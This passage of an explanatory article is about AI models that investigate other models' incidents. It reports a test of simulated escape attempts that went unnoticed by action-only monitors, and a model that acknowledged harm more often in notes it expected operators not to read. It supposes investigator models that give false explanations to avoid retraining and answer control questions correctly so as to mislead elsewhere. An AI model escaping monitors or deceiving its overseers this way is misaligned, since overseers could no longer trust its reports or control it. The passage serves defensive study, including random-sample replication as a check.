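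Neither result shows how often models hide their reasons in ordinary use. The first concerns mathematics, and the second covers only what models do when instructed. But they weaken the argument that a model must write down a complicated reason to act on it. This matters for incidents like the one with Mythos 5, because Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods. Researchers have the most experience interpreting these two kinds of evidence, but both depend on the model knowing its reasons and reporting them honestly.

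AISI also tested how well a monitor does when it sees only a model's actions. In the weakest of its simulated isolated environments, 45 percent of escape attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it refused in 64 percent of all runs. If all the remaining runs included an attempt, about 16 percent of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. Actions alone therefore still reveal a lot, but an investigator that sees only actions may miss the behavior it is supposed to explain.

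### An investigator with reasons to mislead

An investigator might also have a reason to give a false explanation. For example, it might expect the true one to lead developers to retrain a model like itself. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in the incidents it examined, and the models in those incidents were the targets of the investigation rather than the investigators. But Anthropic also found that a model's answers can depend on who it expects to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when a follow-up question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

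Deliberate errors are harder to measure than honest ones. An investigator that recognizes control questions can answer them correctly and mislead only where nobody knows the answer. Its score on the controls would then be no evidence of its accuracy on the other questions. A second investigator of the same kind might have the same reason to mislead, and in a debate both sides might avoid the true explanation.

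The most reliable protection is to check results that don't depend on the investigator's account. People, or a model from another developer, can choose some experiments at random and repeat them with their own software. If 5 percent of an investigator's reported results are false, a random sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one false result. If only one in a thousand is false, the chance is 5 percent. Repetition also works only for claims that come with an experiment. If an investigator concludes from a long transcript that the model was rationalizing, there is no measured result to repeat, and someone would first have to work out what the conclusion predicts.
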